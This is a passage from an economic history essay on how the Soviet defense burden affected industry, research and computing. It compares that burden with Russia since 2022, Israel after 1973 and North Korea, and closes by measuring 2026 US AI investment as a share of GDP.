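Harrison doubts that the limits were ever that sharp. Economies under pressure usually find substitutes and get by with less for a long time. Germany tripled its war production between 1941 and 1944 under heavy bombing, while civilians consumed less and firms built more industrial plant than the bombs destroyed. Its economy collapsed only in early 1945, after years of military attrition.

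The model also requires Soviet spending to follow American spending, and the statistical evidence for that is weak. Chowdhury, Brada and Graves (1990) debated the question in *The Slowdown in Soviet Defense Expenditures*, using data for 1960 to 1984. Brada and Graves had earlier found that American spending influenced Soviet spending, and that Soviet behavior changed in the mid-1970s. Chowdhury objected that the errors in their equation were serially correlated, meaning that a year in which the estimate was too high tended to follow another such year. With such errors, 25 years of data contain less information than they seem to, and weak relationships look strong.

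After correcting for this, Chowdhury found that a 1 percent rise in American spending went with only a 0.05 percent rise in the lower estimate of Soviet spending, down from 0.17 percent, and that the effect was no longer statistically significant. The supposed change in the 1970s also disappeared. Soviet GNP did predict Soviet military spending. A 1 percent rise in GNP went with a 0.8 to 1.0 percent rise in defense spending, which is consistent with a burden that stayed nearly constant for decades. Chowdhury warned that results from so few observations can only be suggestive. The data also cover only the first years of Ronald Reagan's buildup, and a test of year-to-year changes could miss a response that took a decade to design and build.

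The CIA's estimates show no Soviet surge to match the American one during the Reagan years. Soviet procurement stayed flat while American spending climbed in the early 1980s. The three years of faster growth under Gorbachev could have been a delayed reaction to the American buildup. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1989 that the Committee on the Present Danger put Soviet military growth at 7 percent a year. Even at that rate, three years would have raised a burden of 15 percent by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

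The order of events also does not fit the model. Gorbachev chose to relax deterrence, one of the three requirements. If an excessive military requirement had been breaking the economy, relaxing it should have brought some relief, but the collapse came after the cuts began.

The cuts may even have lowered measured output at first. Reducing military spending by 14.2 percent, as Gorbachev had promised, would lower GNP by about 2 percent unless the factories and workers were quickly switched to other production. The recorded collapse was far larger, but its true size is uncertain. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2000) paper on output between 1989 and 1995, communist and post-communist statistics were both deeply flawed, in different ways. For example, new private firms hid part of their output, and some of the lost Soviet production had been worth less than the materials used to make it.

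The arms race could still have contributed to the collapse through politics. Gorbachev was aware of the military burden and wanted to free resources for investment and consumption. If that helped persuade the leadership to attempt the reforms that then disrupted the command economy, military spending was one cause of the collapse, even though the economy could have kept paying for it. Growth regressions cannot test this explanation, because it depends on what a few leaders believed. But it is easier to reconcile with the timing of the collapse than the claim that the Soviet Union ran out of resources.

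## What military priority did to Soviet industry, research and computing

The defense burden is a poor measure of any harm military spending did to productivity, because GNP counts a ruble's worth of microchips the same as a ruble's worth of potatoes.

The Soviet military used a much larger share of the country's machinery than of its food. In a 1975 report on the economic impact of military spending, the CIA estimated that defense and its suppliers used 2 percent of processed food and 22 percent of machinery output in 1970. Defense took 35 percent of numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal automatically, 50 percent of communications equipment, 60 percent of electronics, and 75 percent of the output of the aircraft and shipbuilding industries. These shares are in addition to the 90 percent of integrated circuits that went to defense.

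About 11 million people, 9 percent of everyone employed, worked for defense in 1970, and a third of them were in uniform. In the machinery industries, the defense share was 20 percent in 1973, compared with 13 percent in the United States. The most specific figure for research is still Greenslade's estimate, from about 1970, that defense accounted for three quarters of all research and development. The 1975 report gives no number, but the agency believed that defense took most of the country's best scientists and technicians.

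All these figures predate the 1976 revision. The CIA had calculated the machinery and labor shares by putting its ruble estimates of defense spending into input-output tables and assuming that arms workers produced as much per head as civilian ones. The revision sharply raised the estimate for weapons, so the machinery and labor shares were probably too low, though it is hard to say by how much. The figure for integrated circuits was already so high that it could not have risen much.

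A small purchase can greatly reduce output elsewhere if it uses up something that other producers cannot replace. Suppose a locomotive sells for 1 million rubles and needs 100,000 rubles' worth of castings from a foundry that is already working at capacity. If a tank program takes the castings, the military budget rises by 100,000 rubles and the railway loses a locomotive. The remaining 900,000 rubles' worth of steel, wiring and labor can go to something else if someone redirects it in time. The loss would be close to 100,000 rubles in a flexible economy, but it could be several times that in the Soviet economy.

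The CIA's *USSR Monthly Review* (1982) describes three factories where military production seems to have displaced civilian production. A plant in Kharkov had been a major supplier of engines for diesel-electric locomotives, and its foundry limited how many it could make. It had previously assembled tanks with engines from another plant, but when it began producing the T-64 it had to make the tank engines too, and Soviet locomotive output fell. In Nizhny Tagil, the country's largest railcar plant added 90,000 square meters of space, mainly for railcars. Production of the T-72 tank then took the foundry capacity and skilled workers the plant needed to build more railcars, and national railcar output kept falling. The Gorky truck factory added more than 300,000 square meters during the 1970s and apparently used most of it for armored vehicles, and its output of civilian trucks declined.

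The CIA inferred the cause largely from the timing. Steel output was also falling by the early 1980s, which would have held back railcar production even without the tanks. The Kharkov case is the most convincing of the three because the analysts could identify the foundry that both products needed.

The most advanced weapons competed less directly with civilian production than the ordinary army did. According to the same issue of the review, most of the microelectronics, advanced materials and engine technology in strategic missiles and aircraft was too specialized for civilian industry to use readily. Cutting the ordinary army would have freed more of the labor and materials that farms, railways and energy producers needed.

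### First claim on supplies

Military priority mattered most when deliveries fell short of the plan, as they often did, and officials had to decide who would go without. The CIA gives the example of a plant manager who cannot get a special steel because a defense plant has moved ahead of him in the delivery schedule. When fuel or power ran short, regional officials had to make sure military sites got their supply.

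If the military always receives its full planned amount, civilian users absorb the entire shortfall:

civilian shortfall = total shortfall ÷ (1 − military share)

Here both shortfalls are percentages of the planned amounts. Applying this to the CIA's shares for 1970 shows what would happen if output of each product were 10 percent below plan.

| Product | Military share, 1970 | Civilian shortfall |
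|---|---|---|
| All machinery | 22% | 13% |
| Numerically controlled machine tools | 35% | 15% |
| Communications equipment | 50% | 20% |
| Electronics | 60% | 25% |
| Aircraft and ships | 75% | 40% |
| Integrated circuits | 90% | 100% |

A bad year at the chip plants could therefore leave civilian users with nothing. In practice the military did not always get everything it ordered, so these are upper limits. Still, the risk of a shortage might lead a civilian factory manager to avoid designing a product around components that the military wanted.

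Eight of the 42 industrial ministries specialized in weapons and military equipment. A Military-Industrial Commission, with members from those ministries and the Ministry of Defense, coordinated their work and could call on other ministries for help. The eight ministries also made much of their own machinery, so they depended less on outside suppliers. By 1975 the CIA attributed the efficiency of arms factories more to getting people and materials when they needed them than to getting better ones.

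That advantage was hard to extend to civilian industry. The agency reasoned that a tank factory could make tractors just as efficiently if the tractors had the same priority, but that the leadership could favor only a narrow range of products at once. Priority meant getting materials such as steel before other factories did, so not every factory could have it. For 25 years Soviet leaders tried to raise civilian productivity by bringing in managers and methods from the defense industry, but they could not give the whole civilian economy the defense industry's priority.

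### Inspectors, reserve capacity and secrecy

Civilian customers usually had to accept whatever a factory sent them, but the armed forces kept their own officers in every plant with substantial military contracts. These officers tested the output, rejected bad work and independently estimated its cost. *Providing for Defense* (Harrison 2001) uses archives mainly from the Stalin era to describe how managers responded. Before accepting a contract, managers held out for loose cost limits or illegal cash advances. Afterward, they hid their costs and raised their prices. They also gave the inspectors bonuses and services until the government banned this.

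Managers could not stop the inspectors from rejecting defective goods, so they looked for ways to be paid for them anyway. Some producers of goods with both military and civilian uses made defective batches on purpose, because they could sell the rejects to other customers at a better price. The army still got equipment that worked. Harrison considers the waste a drawback of a system that eventually delivered both mass production and rapid innovation.

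The army also had to defend its priority. In February 1935 the defense commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, accused heavy industry of missing its arms targets and favoring civilian customers. When his officials and the industry's compared records, they found that industry had been right about almost everything except aircraft, and that the army's staff had failed to count some of the guns it had received. Reconciling the records took a special effort, but afterward both sides knew how many weapons had changed hands. Civilian customers had little chance to check on their suppliers in this way.

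Preparing for war also tied up factories in peacetime. By the end of the 1930s, nearly every enterprise and locality had an assignment for wartime production, though Harrison doubts that all of them had the means to carry it out. The defense industry kept far more capacity than it needed in peacetime, along with the managers and workers to run it, and used some of the spare capacity for civilian orders. The CIA saw the campaign to make arms plants produce consumer goods partly as a way to keep production and design teams busy between weapons programs.

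Civilians therefore got some of the reserve capacity back, but the military decided when. A half-idle factory also counts fully toward the capital stock but adds little to output, so reserve capacity may explain a small part of why Soviet capital grew so much faster than GNP.

Secrecy protected military plans from foreigners, and every agency had a "first department" that handled defense information and dealt with the security services. Harrison describes how factory managers also treated their production costs as state secrets so that military buyers could not check their prices. In January 1935 Georgy Piatakov, the deputy commissar for heavy industry, proposed on grounds of national security that arms factories stop reporting to the finance ministry and the planners' statistical office. The government made limited concessions but insisted on receiving the totals. A factory that could hide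 its costs could use more labor and materials than it needed, which left less for civilian producers.

The priority system became less effective. Davis (2002), in *The defence sector in the economy of a declining superpower*, dates the change to 1976–85, when defense institutions began to face more of the shortages that were normal elsewhere in the economy. These dates nearly match the plateau in weapons procurement, which is some reason to think that the shortages contributed to it, regardless of what the leadership had decided.

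Military priority could shift shortages from one user to another, but it did not increase the supply of steel. Weapons factories still depended on the ordinary economy for power, transport and raw materials. The railcars that Nizhny Tagil had not built would have carried some of the country's coal and steel. In 1982 the CIA reported that Soviet oil production was almost flat and that coal and steel output was falling.

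### Whether the military starved civilian research

Allen's argument that the arms race lowered productivity growth is mainly about research. He cites *Long-run decline in Soviet R&D productivity* (Kontorovich, 1990), which used Soviet statistics on new prototypes to measure how much new technology became available. The number of prototypes that industry brought into use each year fell from the 1960s to 1985, and most of the fall was in civilian products. Allen also cites the economist Robert Campbell, who found that defense ministries took most of the additional research staff and other resources in the decade before 1985.

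However, an essay quoted on the blog Nintil cites Easterly and Fischer as showing that civilian research increased substantially between 1959 and 1984. If that is correct, the arms race did not reduce the amount of civilian research, though it may have slowed its growth.

Both sides could be right about the facts. Suppose a country has 500 civilian and 500 military researchers and hires 400 more, 300 of whom go to the military. The number of civilian researchers grows by 20 percent, even though the military gets three quarters of the new staff and the civilian share falls from 50 to 43 percent. Campbell looked at who received the increase over ten years, while the claim about Easterly and Fischer concerns the total over twenty-five years.

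Kontorovich measured the results of research rather than the effort that went into it. A count of prototypes treats a new tractor and a minor new tool alike, and it can fall because designs have become more complicated. The Soviet government also hid much of its military research under civilian budget headings, so some of the recorded growth in civilian research may have been military. If civilian research did grow while producing fewer new products, each researcher was achieving less, and the loss of researchers to military work cannot fully explain the decline.

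One reason may have been that managers had little use for new designs. Allen summarizes the economist Joseph Berliner's argument that managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and introducing a new product or process temporarily slowed output. The organization that made two thirds of Soviet oilfield equipment switched its research facilities to ordinary production because demand for drilling rigs was so heavy, not because of a military order. Allen objects that the bonus incentives were decades old and so cannot explain why productivity growth dropped around 1970.

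The spread of continuous casting, a more efficient way to make steel, suggests that research was only part of the problem. In 1970 the Soviet Union, Italy and the United States used it for similar shares of their steel. By 1987 the share had grown about fourfold in the Soviet Union, more than fourteenfold in the United States and more than twentyfold in Italy, according to figures from the economist János Kornai that Nintil reproduces. Soviet steelmakers already had the technique but were slow to install it. A shortage of new machinery could have held them back, and the military's demands on the machinery industry may have contributed to the shortage.

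Studies of the oil and gas industry give the clearest evidence of harm. The industry was the leadership's top civilian priority in the 1970s and 1980s, but Thane Gustafson, cited by Allen, found that it kept losing people and equipment to the military. Six new gas pipelines needed 21,000 kilometers of wide pipe, and the Soviet Union imported nearly all of it because building the mills would have taken too long. The Nevsky factory in Leningrad made a satisfactory 10-megawatt compressor for pumping gas by the mid-1970s, but it never made a reliable 25-megawatt one. Gustafson blamed competition from military programs more than any technical difficulty. Even so, the most successful large Soviet compressor used a converted jet engine from the aviation ministry.

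The compressor is one of many cases in which military work also helped civilians. The CIA thought that military and space programs were mainly responsible for developing Soviet electronics, nuclear power and high-quality materials. The programs also gave the state a reason to train scientists. The number of scientists and engineers with graduate degrees rose from 54,000 in 1950 to 298,000 in 1972, and the agency doubted that training would have continued at that pace without the military competition. Without the arms race, the military would have taken a smaller share of Soviet researchers, but there might have been fewer researchers overall.

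Estimates of the total loss depend on whether they include research. In 1975 the CIA simulated a Soviet economy that had spent only 6 percent of GNP on defense throughout 1951–71 and had moved the freed workers and equipment mainly into industry and construction. In the simulation, GNP grew 6.4 percent a year instead of 6.1 percent and was 5.5 percent larger by 1971. The simulation used the agency's old, low estimates of defense spending and did not include any gain from extra civilian research.

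Annual Soviet productivity growth fell by about 2 percentage points between the 1960s and the early 1980s. Allen calculates that if the Cold War caused the entire fall, it accounts for more than half of the slowdown in economic growth. This is an upper limit, because Allen attributes part of the fall to bad investment. Diverting research to the military probably did reduce growth, but by less than this. The evidence that it hurt particular industries, such as gas compressor manufacturing, is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of its effect on the whole economy.

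### Atomic bombs and rockets

The same research system built an atomic bomb by 1949 and launched the first satellite in 1957. According to Harrison, Stalin put the bomb project under a Special Committee that had no members from the armed forces. When the minister responsible for uranium wanted more resources than the chief planner would allow, the two argued over it under this arrangement, near the top of the government.

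The leadership also knew that a bomb was possible, because the United States had exploded one. Officials used information from Soviet spies to direct Soviet scientists and check their work. At the first Soviet uranium enrichment plant, the Leningrad engineer I. N. Voznesensky persuaded the authorities to try a filter he had designed, which he promoted as patriotic. It did not work, and after expensive failures and delays the plant returned to the American design.

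Officials found research much harder to manage when nobody had yet shown what would work. In the 1930s they spent many millions of rubles on steam turbines and rockets for aircraft. They wrote off the steam turbines as bad luck. The rocket project produced an aircraft that flew at no more than 140 kilometers an hour for less than two minutes, and the authorities sentenced one of its leading designers, Sergei Korolev, to ten years of forced labor. Korolev later led the Soviet space program. But Harrison thinks that even unlimited funding in the 1930s would have brought no significant return within a decade. By then the country had fought a war in which rocket aircraft made no difference.

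Progress reports were little help in choosing between such projects. They listed the number of research topics, the percentage of the budget spent and the number of prototypes built, so a promising idea that needed ten more years could look the same as a hopeless one. The state tried to make up for this by making designers compete, watching them closely and threatening them with prison. Harrison finds that the mistrust itself sometimes hurt results. German rocket specialists deported to the Soviet Union in 1946 achieved little because officials kept them away from the main programs.

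The state could at least tell whether a bomb or missile program had succeeded, because a test would show whether the weapon worked. The armed forces needed these weapons in limited numbers and would accept a very high cost. The leadership could give one such program the best scientists and first claim on materials without reforming the rest of industry.

### Chips and copied computers

The Soviet computer industry had to meet much broader demands, because a useful computer needed reliable chips, storage devices, printers, software and people to maintain it, all of which had to keep improving. In 1962 the government made Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow, the center of its microelectronics industry. The electronics ministry was one of several that worked mainly for the military.

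Soviet institutes had designed their own computers since the early 1950s, but programs written for one model often would not run on another. IBM had solved this problem with System/360, a range of computers announced in 1964 that could all run the same software. At the end of 1967 the Soviet government decided to build a compatible range of its own, and it later brought in its Eastern European allies. Soviet designers could now expect access to a large stock of existing programs. They also had a foreign product that they knew would work, as the bomb program had.

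IBM delivered its first System/360 machines in 1965. The first Soviet equivalents went into production around 1972, when IBM was already selling the successor, System/370. By that measure the Soviet Union was about seven years behind. If the number of components on the best chips doubles every two years, as it roughly did in this period, a lag of seven years means that the leader's chips have about eleven times as many:

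2^(7 ÷ 2) ≈ 11

A country can therefore improve its chips as fast as the leader and still have only a small fraction of the leader's computing power per chip. A lag of a few years mattered less with weapons, since a bomb seven years behind the American one could still deter an attack.

Measuring the lag by when the first machine was built probably understates it. The CIA observed in 1975 that, compared with the United States, Western Europe and Japan, the Soviet Union had great difficulty moving new products from development into successful series production. Engineers can hand-pick the few good chips a prototype needs, but a factory making thousands of computers needs a steady supply.

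The Soviet Union also bought or stole computing technology that it could not make well. By 1982 the CIA had counted more than 1,300 computer systems that the country had imported since 1972, at a total cost of $400 million, or about $300,000 each. Nearly all were minicomputers, generally for research and development. The Soviet Union had also obtained chip-making technology, materials and equipment worth several hundred million dollars, some of it illegally. Western governments restricted such exports through a coordinating committee, COCOM. The CIA thought that tighter restrictions would hurt the Soviet Union most in microelectronics and large computers, because countries outside the committee could supply minicomputers.

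Export controls made it harder for the Soviet Union to catch up, but they do not explain why it fell behind. The military's large share of chip output may be part of the reason. The American armed forces also bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits, but commercial buyers overtook them within a decade. Commercial orders let manufacturers produce far more chips, learn from the experience and cut prices. In 1970 defense still took nearly all Soviet chips, so Zelenograd had few civilian customers.

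The diversion of chips to the military can't explain the whole Soviet lag in electronics, because military electronics were behind too. The CIA expected the Soviet Union and its allies to need Western microelectronics for missile guidance, airborne radar and electronic warfare. Chip and computer makers belonged to the favored ministries and had first claim on supplies, yet they still relied on foreign equipment. This suggests that the more important causes were problems that priority could not fix, such as poor materials from ordinary suppliers and bonuses that rewarded quantity. Copying American designs added to the delay, since Soviet engineers could not start until the Americans had finished.

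By 1987 the technological lag was worrying the Soviet military. *Gorbachev's Economy*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a study for the Joint Economic Committee of Congress which found that Soviet defense leaders were going along with Gorbachev's economic reforms because they feared the alternative was worse. Western economies were advancing quickly in the technologies that the next generation of weapons would need, including computers, lasers and telecommunications, and the Soviet Union was falling behind.

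## Other countries that carried heavy military burdens

The Soviet Union carried a large defense burden for decades in a command economy, so its history alone cannot show whether the size of the burden, its duration or the economic system caused the damage. Israel after 1973 had a larger burden for a shorter time, in a mixed economy. Russia has had a smaller one since 2022, in a mostly private economy. North Korea resembles the Soviet Union in all three respects, but its state has survived.

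### Russia since 2022

Russian firms set most of their own prices and people choose their own jobs, but the state directs arms production, mainly through orders to companies it controls. In *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (2026), Julian Cooper, the specialist who had tried to explain the Konoplev figures, uses the federal budget to estimate total military spending. He adds items such as military pensions and the National Guard to the official defense line.

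| Year | Military spending, share of GDP | Real change in military spending | GDP growth | Federal social spending on civilians, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.6% | −5.2% | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 30% | −1.4% | 3.3% |
| 2023 | 5.3% | 19% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 2024 | 7.2% | 38% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| 2025 | 7.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 2026, original budget | 6.3% | −13% | 1.3% | 2.4% |

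After inflation, Russia spent about 2.3 times as much on its military in 2025 as in 2021, while GDP grew by 9 percent. If 2021 output is set at 100, military spending rose from 3.6 to about 8.2 while total output rose to about 109. More than half of the growth therefore went to the military, and the rest of the economy grew by about 1 percent a year.

Germany's foreign intelligence service puts the burden for 2025 higher, at about 10 percent of GDP. According to Euromaidan Press' *Half of Russia's budget now goes to war*, the service found that actual spending was 66 percent above the official figure, because the Russian government books military construction, computing and payments to soldiers' families under civilian headings. That implies an official figure of about 6 percent, close to the 6.4 percent that Cooper gives for the defense line alone. Cooper's total of 7.5 percent already includes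 several of the same hidden items, so it is the figure to compare with the German 10 percent. Cooper leaves out about 1 trillion rubles that regional governments spent on payments to recruits, the wounded and the families of the dead. Including those payments would raise Cooper's total to about 8 percent.

The fall planned for 2026 has probably not happened. Kluge, in *Russian military spending surges by 30% in early 2026*, counted 5.9 trillion rubles of military spending in the first quarter, about 40 percent of the full-year military budget. By September the government expected total federal spending of 48.6 trillion rubles, according to Reuters' *Russia raises 2027 military spending by 27%, budget documents show* (2026). That is 4.5 trillion more than in the original budget. If all the extra money went to the military, the burden would be about 8.3 percent of GDP. The government keeps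 actual military spending secret. For 2027 it plans to spend 17.1 trillion rubles on the official defense line alone, 27 percent more than previously planned.

Russia has paid for the war with oil and gas revenue, higher taxes, savings and borrowing. In January 2026 it raised value-added tax from 20 to 22 percent, and Reuters reports that it also plans a windfall tax on metals and mining companies. The government now expects a 2026 deficit of 3.2 percent of GDP, or about 7.4 trillion rubles, which is twice its original plan. The liquid part of its sovereign wealth fund held 4.2 trillion rubles in January, a little over half that amount. Meduza's *Russia plans to run budget deficits for the next three years* (2026) reports planned deficits of about 2 percent of GDP a year through 2029.

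Deficits of that size would be easy to finance at low interest rates, but Russian rates are high. Cooper cites an estimate that debt service and interest-linked subsidies for mortgages, farms and small businesses rose from 4 percent of federal spending in 2022 to 14 percent in the 2025 budget.

Russia's interest rates are high because the extra spending came when few workers were idle. Unemployment was only 2.2 percent in 2025. Andrei Kostin, the head of the state bank VTB, publicly blamed inflation on military spending because it raised production in industries that make nothing for consumers to buy. Russians faced higher prices rather than the longer queues Soviet shoppers would have faced, and the central bank responded by raising its key interest rate to 21 percent.

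By October 2026 the key rate was down to 14 percent, but annual inflation was still 6.8 percent. Xinhua's *Russian central bank keeps key rate unchanged at 14 pct* (2026) reports that the bank expected inflation of 7.1 to 7.6 percent by the end of the year, against a target of 4 percent. Elvira Nabiullina, the bank's governor, attributed much of the recent pressure on prices to a temporary loss of production capacity in some industries. Fewer firms were short of workers as timber and steel companies cut staff, but chemical and pharmaceutical companies were still looking for workers. In November, the newspaper Vedomosti reported that the bank still expected to cut rates but might raise them again if inflation did not slow.

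High interest rates have an effect similar to that of the Soviet system of military priority. Civilian firms and households borrow less, while the state keeps paying for arms orders whatever the rate. BOFIT's *Russia's GDP growth modest and government deficit on the rise* (2025), from the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reported that war-related industries were growing rapidly while other industries stagnated or shrank. Cooper found output falling in almost every civilian branch of industry. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) went further and described nearly all civilian sectors as in recession or close to it. Its assessment should be treated with some caution because Estonia strongly supports Ukraine. Nabiullina, by contrast, reported in October that production was growing across a wide range of industries.

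Truck making shows how the Soviet economy and today's Russian economy differ. The Soviet factory at Gorky made fewer civilian trucks because it used the space for armored vehicles. At Kamaz, Russia's leading truck maker, sales fell by about a fifth in the first nine months of 2025. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) attributes the downturn in vehicle sales to expensive credit, weak demand from transport and construction companies, and a surge in imports the year before, mainly from China. Russian buyers can usually still get a vehicle, which was often not true of Soviet buyers.

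Russia's federal social spending on civilians was also a quarter lower in 2025 than in 2021, after inflation. Cooper thinks most Russians are unaware of this.

Russia's defense ministry has also found savings. Andrei Belousov, an economist who became defense minister in 2024, claimed to have saved nearly 1 trillion rubles in 2025. Drones have made tanks and heavy trucks easy to destroy, so the army has turned to cheap drones, motorcycles and old civilian vans, some bought by volunteers.

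None of this has forced Russia to stop. In its October forecast, BOFIT (2026) expected growth of about 1 percent in 2026 and half a percent in 2027, but judged that Russia could still finance and supply the war. High oil prices, which followed the outbreak of war between Iran, Israel and the United States early in the year, are providing much of the relief.

Russia shows signs of strain at about half the Soviet burden, probably because spending rose so quickly. Its defense share doubled in four years, at a time when nearly everyone already had a job. The Soviet share rose far more gradually after 1970, so planners had much longer to adjust.

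### Israel after 1973

Israel's burden was much heavier. It spent around a fifth of its GDP on defense before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, roughly 30 percent in the mid-1970s, and still around 20 percent in the early 1980s. Estimates differ by several points, partly because much of the spending went to American weapons, which can be valued in different ways and counted at different times.

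American military aid paid for part of Israel's defense burden. In 1984 the aid was about $1.7 billion, or roughly 6 percent of Israeli GDP. The total burden was about 20 percent of GDP, so Israel had to cover about 14 percent from its own output that year, close to the Soviet share. Half of the aid was loans, however, so Israel was deferring some of the cost. From 1985 all American military aid to Israel was in grants.

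The government covered much of the rest by borrowing and printing money. It also kept subsidizing food and other basic goods, so defense was only one cause of its deficits, which were above 10 percent of GDP in most of these years. Prices rose by about 450 percent during 1984. Economic growth averaged about 3 percent a year from the 1973 war until 1985, down from close to 10 percent before the war. As in the Soviet case, the slowdown is hard to attribute to defense alone, because oil prices quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74 and growth slowed in most rich countries.

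In July 1985 Israel's national unity government cut subsidies and other spending, including defense. It also devalued the currency, temporarily froze wages and prices, and stopped the central bank from financing the deficit. The United States supported the program with an extra $1.5 billion. Inflation fell to about 20 percent in 1986.

Two years later the cabinet canceled the Lavi, an Israeli-designed fighter whose development employed several thousand people. Many of the project's engineers moved to civilian technology companies, and Israelis often credit them with helping to build the country's high-tech industry. Greenslade had doubted that Soviet civilian industry could make good use of weapons scientists without deep reform. Moving into civilian work was much easier for Israeli engineers because they could join or start companies that sold abroad.

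By 2000 defense took only about 8 percent of GDP. Most of that fall came from growth. Israeli GDP roughly doubled between 1985 and 2000, so if defense fell from 20 to 8 percent of it, real defense spending fell by only about a fifth:

(8% × 2) ÷ 20% = 0.8

Israel was able to cut military spending because it faced less danger from its neighbors. It had made peace with Egypt, its strongest enemy, in 1979, and it withdrew from most of Lebanon in 1985. Military spending fell below 5 percent of GDP before the war that began in October 2023, then rose to nearly 9 percent in 2024.

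### North Korea

North Korea, a command economy, has carried a very heavy military burden for about sixty years, but nobody outside the country knows how heavy. In 1962 its leaders adopted a policy of building up the economy and the armed forces together. By the late 1960s the government reported spending about 30 percent of the state budget on defense. In 1972 the reported share dropped to about 17 percent, although the army had not shrunk. Outside analysts generally think the government moved the spending to other budget headings, as Soviet officials had done. In recent years it has reported a share of about 16 percent almost every year, which is hard to believe.

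Foreign estimates are not much better, because North Korea does not publish regular national accounts. The US State Department put the burden at roughly a fifth to a quarter of GDP for much of the 2010s, with spending of about $4 billion a year. That spending is 25 percent of GDP if GDP is $16 billion, a figure near the low end of published estimates. But some estimates that adjust for low North Korean prices put GDP at about $40 billion, which would make the burden only 10 percent. Outsiders know too few of the prices the army pays to choose between the two percentages.

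Counting soldiers avoids the problem of prices. North Korea is thought to have about 1.2 million people in uniform, nearly 5 percent of its population, compared with about 1.5 percent in the Soviet Union in 1970. Even this comparison overstates North Korea's burden, since its soldiers spend much of their time farming and building.

For decades the Soviet Union and China supplied North Korea with oil, food and machinery on easy terms. Around 1991 Soviet support ended and Soviet trade with North Korea collapsed. Factories and fertilizer plants ran short of fuel, floods ruined harvests, and a famine in the mid-1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people and, by some estimates, more than 2 million. The leadership responded by giving the army even higher political priority, under a policy it called "military first."

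The state survived the famine and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. It now depends on China for most of its trade, and also earns money from workers abroad, stolen cryptocurrency and, since 2023, large arms sales to Russia. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy grew by more than 3 percent in both 2023 and 2024, but that income per person is still about a thirtieth of the South's. Military spending cannot explain the whole gap, because North Korea has also had central planning, little foreign trade and, since 2006, United Nations sanctions.

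### Size, length and the command system

Israel's experience is good evidence that a burden as large as the Soviet one need not bring down a state or permanently slow its growth, at least when it lasts little more than a decade and an ally pays for part of it. North Korea shows that a government can keep a heavy burden for much longer, even through a famine, if it is willing to keep its people poor and can suppress opposition. In both countries the leadership's choices mattered at least as much as the economic limits, since Israel's leaders cut defense when inflation became intolerable and North Korea's protected the army while people were starving.

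The cases are much less useful for separating the effect of the command system from that of a long burden. A burden can be above or below 15 percent of output, last more or less than thirty years, and fall on a command economy or a market one. That gives eight combinations, and these four countries cover only three of them:

| Burden | Length | Economy | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent or more | Thirty years or more | Command | Soviet Union, probably North Korea |
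| 15 percent or more | Less than thirty years | Mixed or market | Israel |
| Less than 15 percent | Less than thirty years | Mixed or market | Russia since 2022 |

The most useful comparison would be a market economy that spent 15 percent of its output on the military for thirty years, but there is no such case. Without one, neither case studies nor cross-country regressions can show whether the Soviet economy would have done much better with markets and the same military burden.

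The Soviet Union and North Korea are in the same row, but only the Soviet Union collapsed, so something other than the economic system and the size and length of the burden must matter. Political control is a more convincing explanation than foreign support. Gorbachev loosened political control while reforming the economy, and the North Korean leadership never did. Foreign support does not explain the difference by itself, because North Korea survived the loss of most of its support, while the Soviet Union gave more aid than it received.

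Differences in trade and threat also limit the comparison. Russia can import Chinese vehicles and drone parts and pay for them with oil, so its factories do not have to make everything the army and households need. Israelis accepted high taxes and long military service partly because neighboring armies had attacked them within living memory. Russia has also been at war for less than five years, so nobody knows how its economy would look after another ten at the same burden, or with oil at half the price.

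## AI spending today and what a Soviet-sized share would buy

By a broad measure, the United States was spending about 2.5 percent of its output on AI in late 2026, a sixth of the 15 percent that the Soviet Union spent on defense. China was spending well under 1 percent. Private companies pay for almost all of the American spending. The Chinese state pays for a larger share of China's spending, but through so many channels that the exact amount is unknown.

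### The American buildout

The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated US investment in data centers and their computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. But companies bought plenty of computers before the AI boom. Furman estimated that spending above the 2015–2022 trend was 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, and expected it to reach 1.6 percent by the end of the year.

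In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Juniewicz (2026) applied a similar method to official statistics and got 0.8 percent for the first quarter. The two estimates treat networking equipment differently, but spending growth probably explains much of the gap. Capital spending by the four largest builders, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, rose 22 percent between the second and third quarters alone.

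Those four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter and expected to spend $720 to $740 billion over the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which compiles their financial reports. This was nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The company totals are only a rough guide to AI investment. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that they include spending unrelated to AI and that the companies increasingly lease data centers. Meta, for example, is paying only a fifth of the $41 billion cost of its projects in Louisiana and Texas and will rent the finished buildings.

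| Measure | Period | Yearly rate | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US computers, communications equipment and data centers (Furman) | Late 2026 | $840 billion | 2.5% |
| The part above trend (Furman) | Third quarter of 2026 | About $440 billion | 1.3% |
| The part due to AI (Juniewicz) | First quarter of 2026 | About $260 billion | 0.8% |
| Four companies' capital spending worldwide (Fitzgerald) | 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.2% |

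Furman assumes that American companies import three quarters of the extra equipment and construction. Soviet forces used mostly Soviet goods, so a given share of GDP took more from Soviet factories than the same share takes from American factories today.

American investment outside AI has weakened. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, and factory construction fell by 22 percent in a year. The AI boom may have contributed by keeping interest rates higher, but an earlier wave of factory building was also ending.

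The US government's direct contribution is small. Its main program for chip factories, the CHIPS Act of 2022, set aside $39 billion in grants over several years, which is less than three weeks of capital spending by the four companies at their 2026 rate. Tax breaks add to this, but the companies decide what to build. Ownership has also shifted toward private companies worldwide. Epoch AI found that industry's share of the computing power in a large sample of AI supercomputers rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025.

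### Private and state money in China

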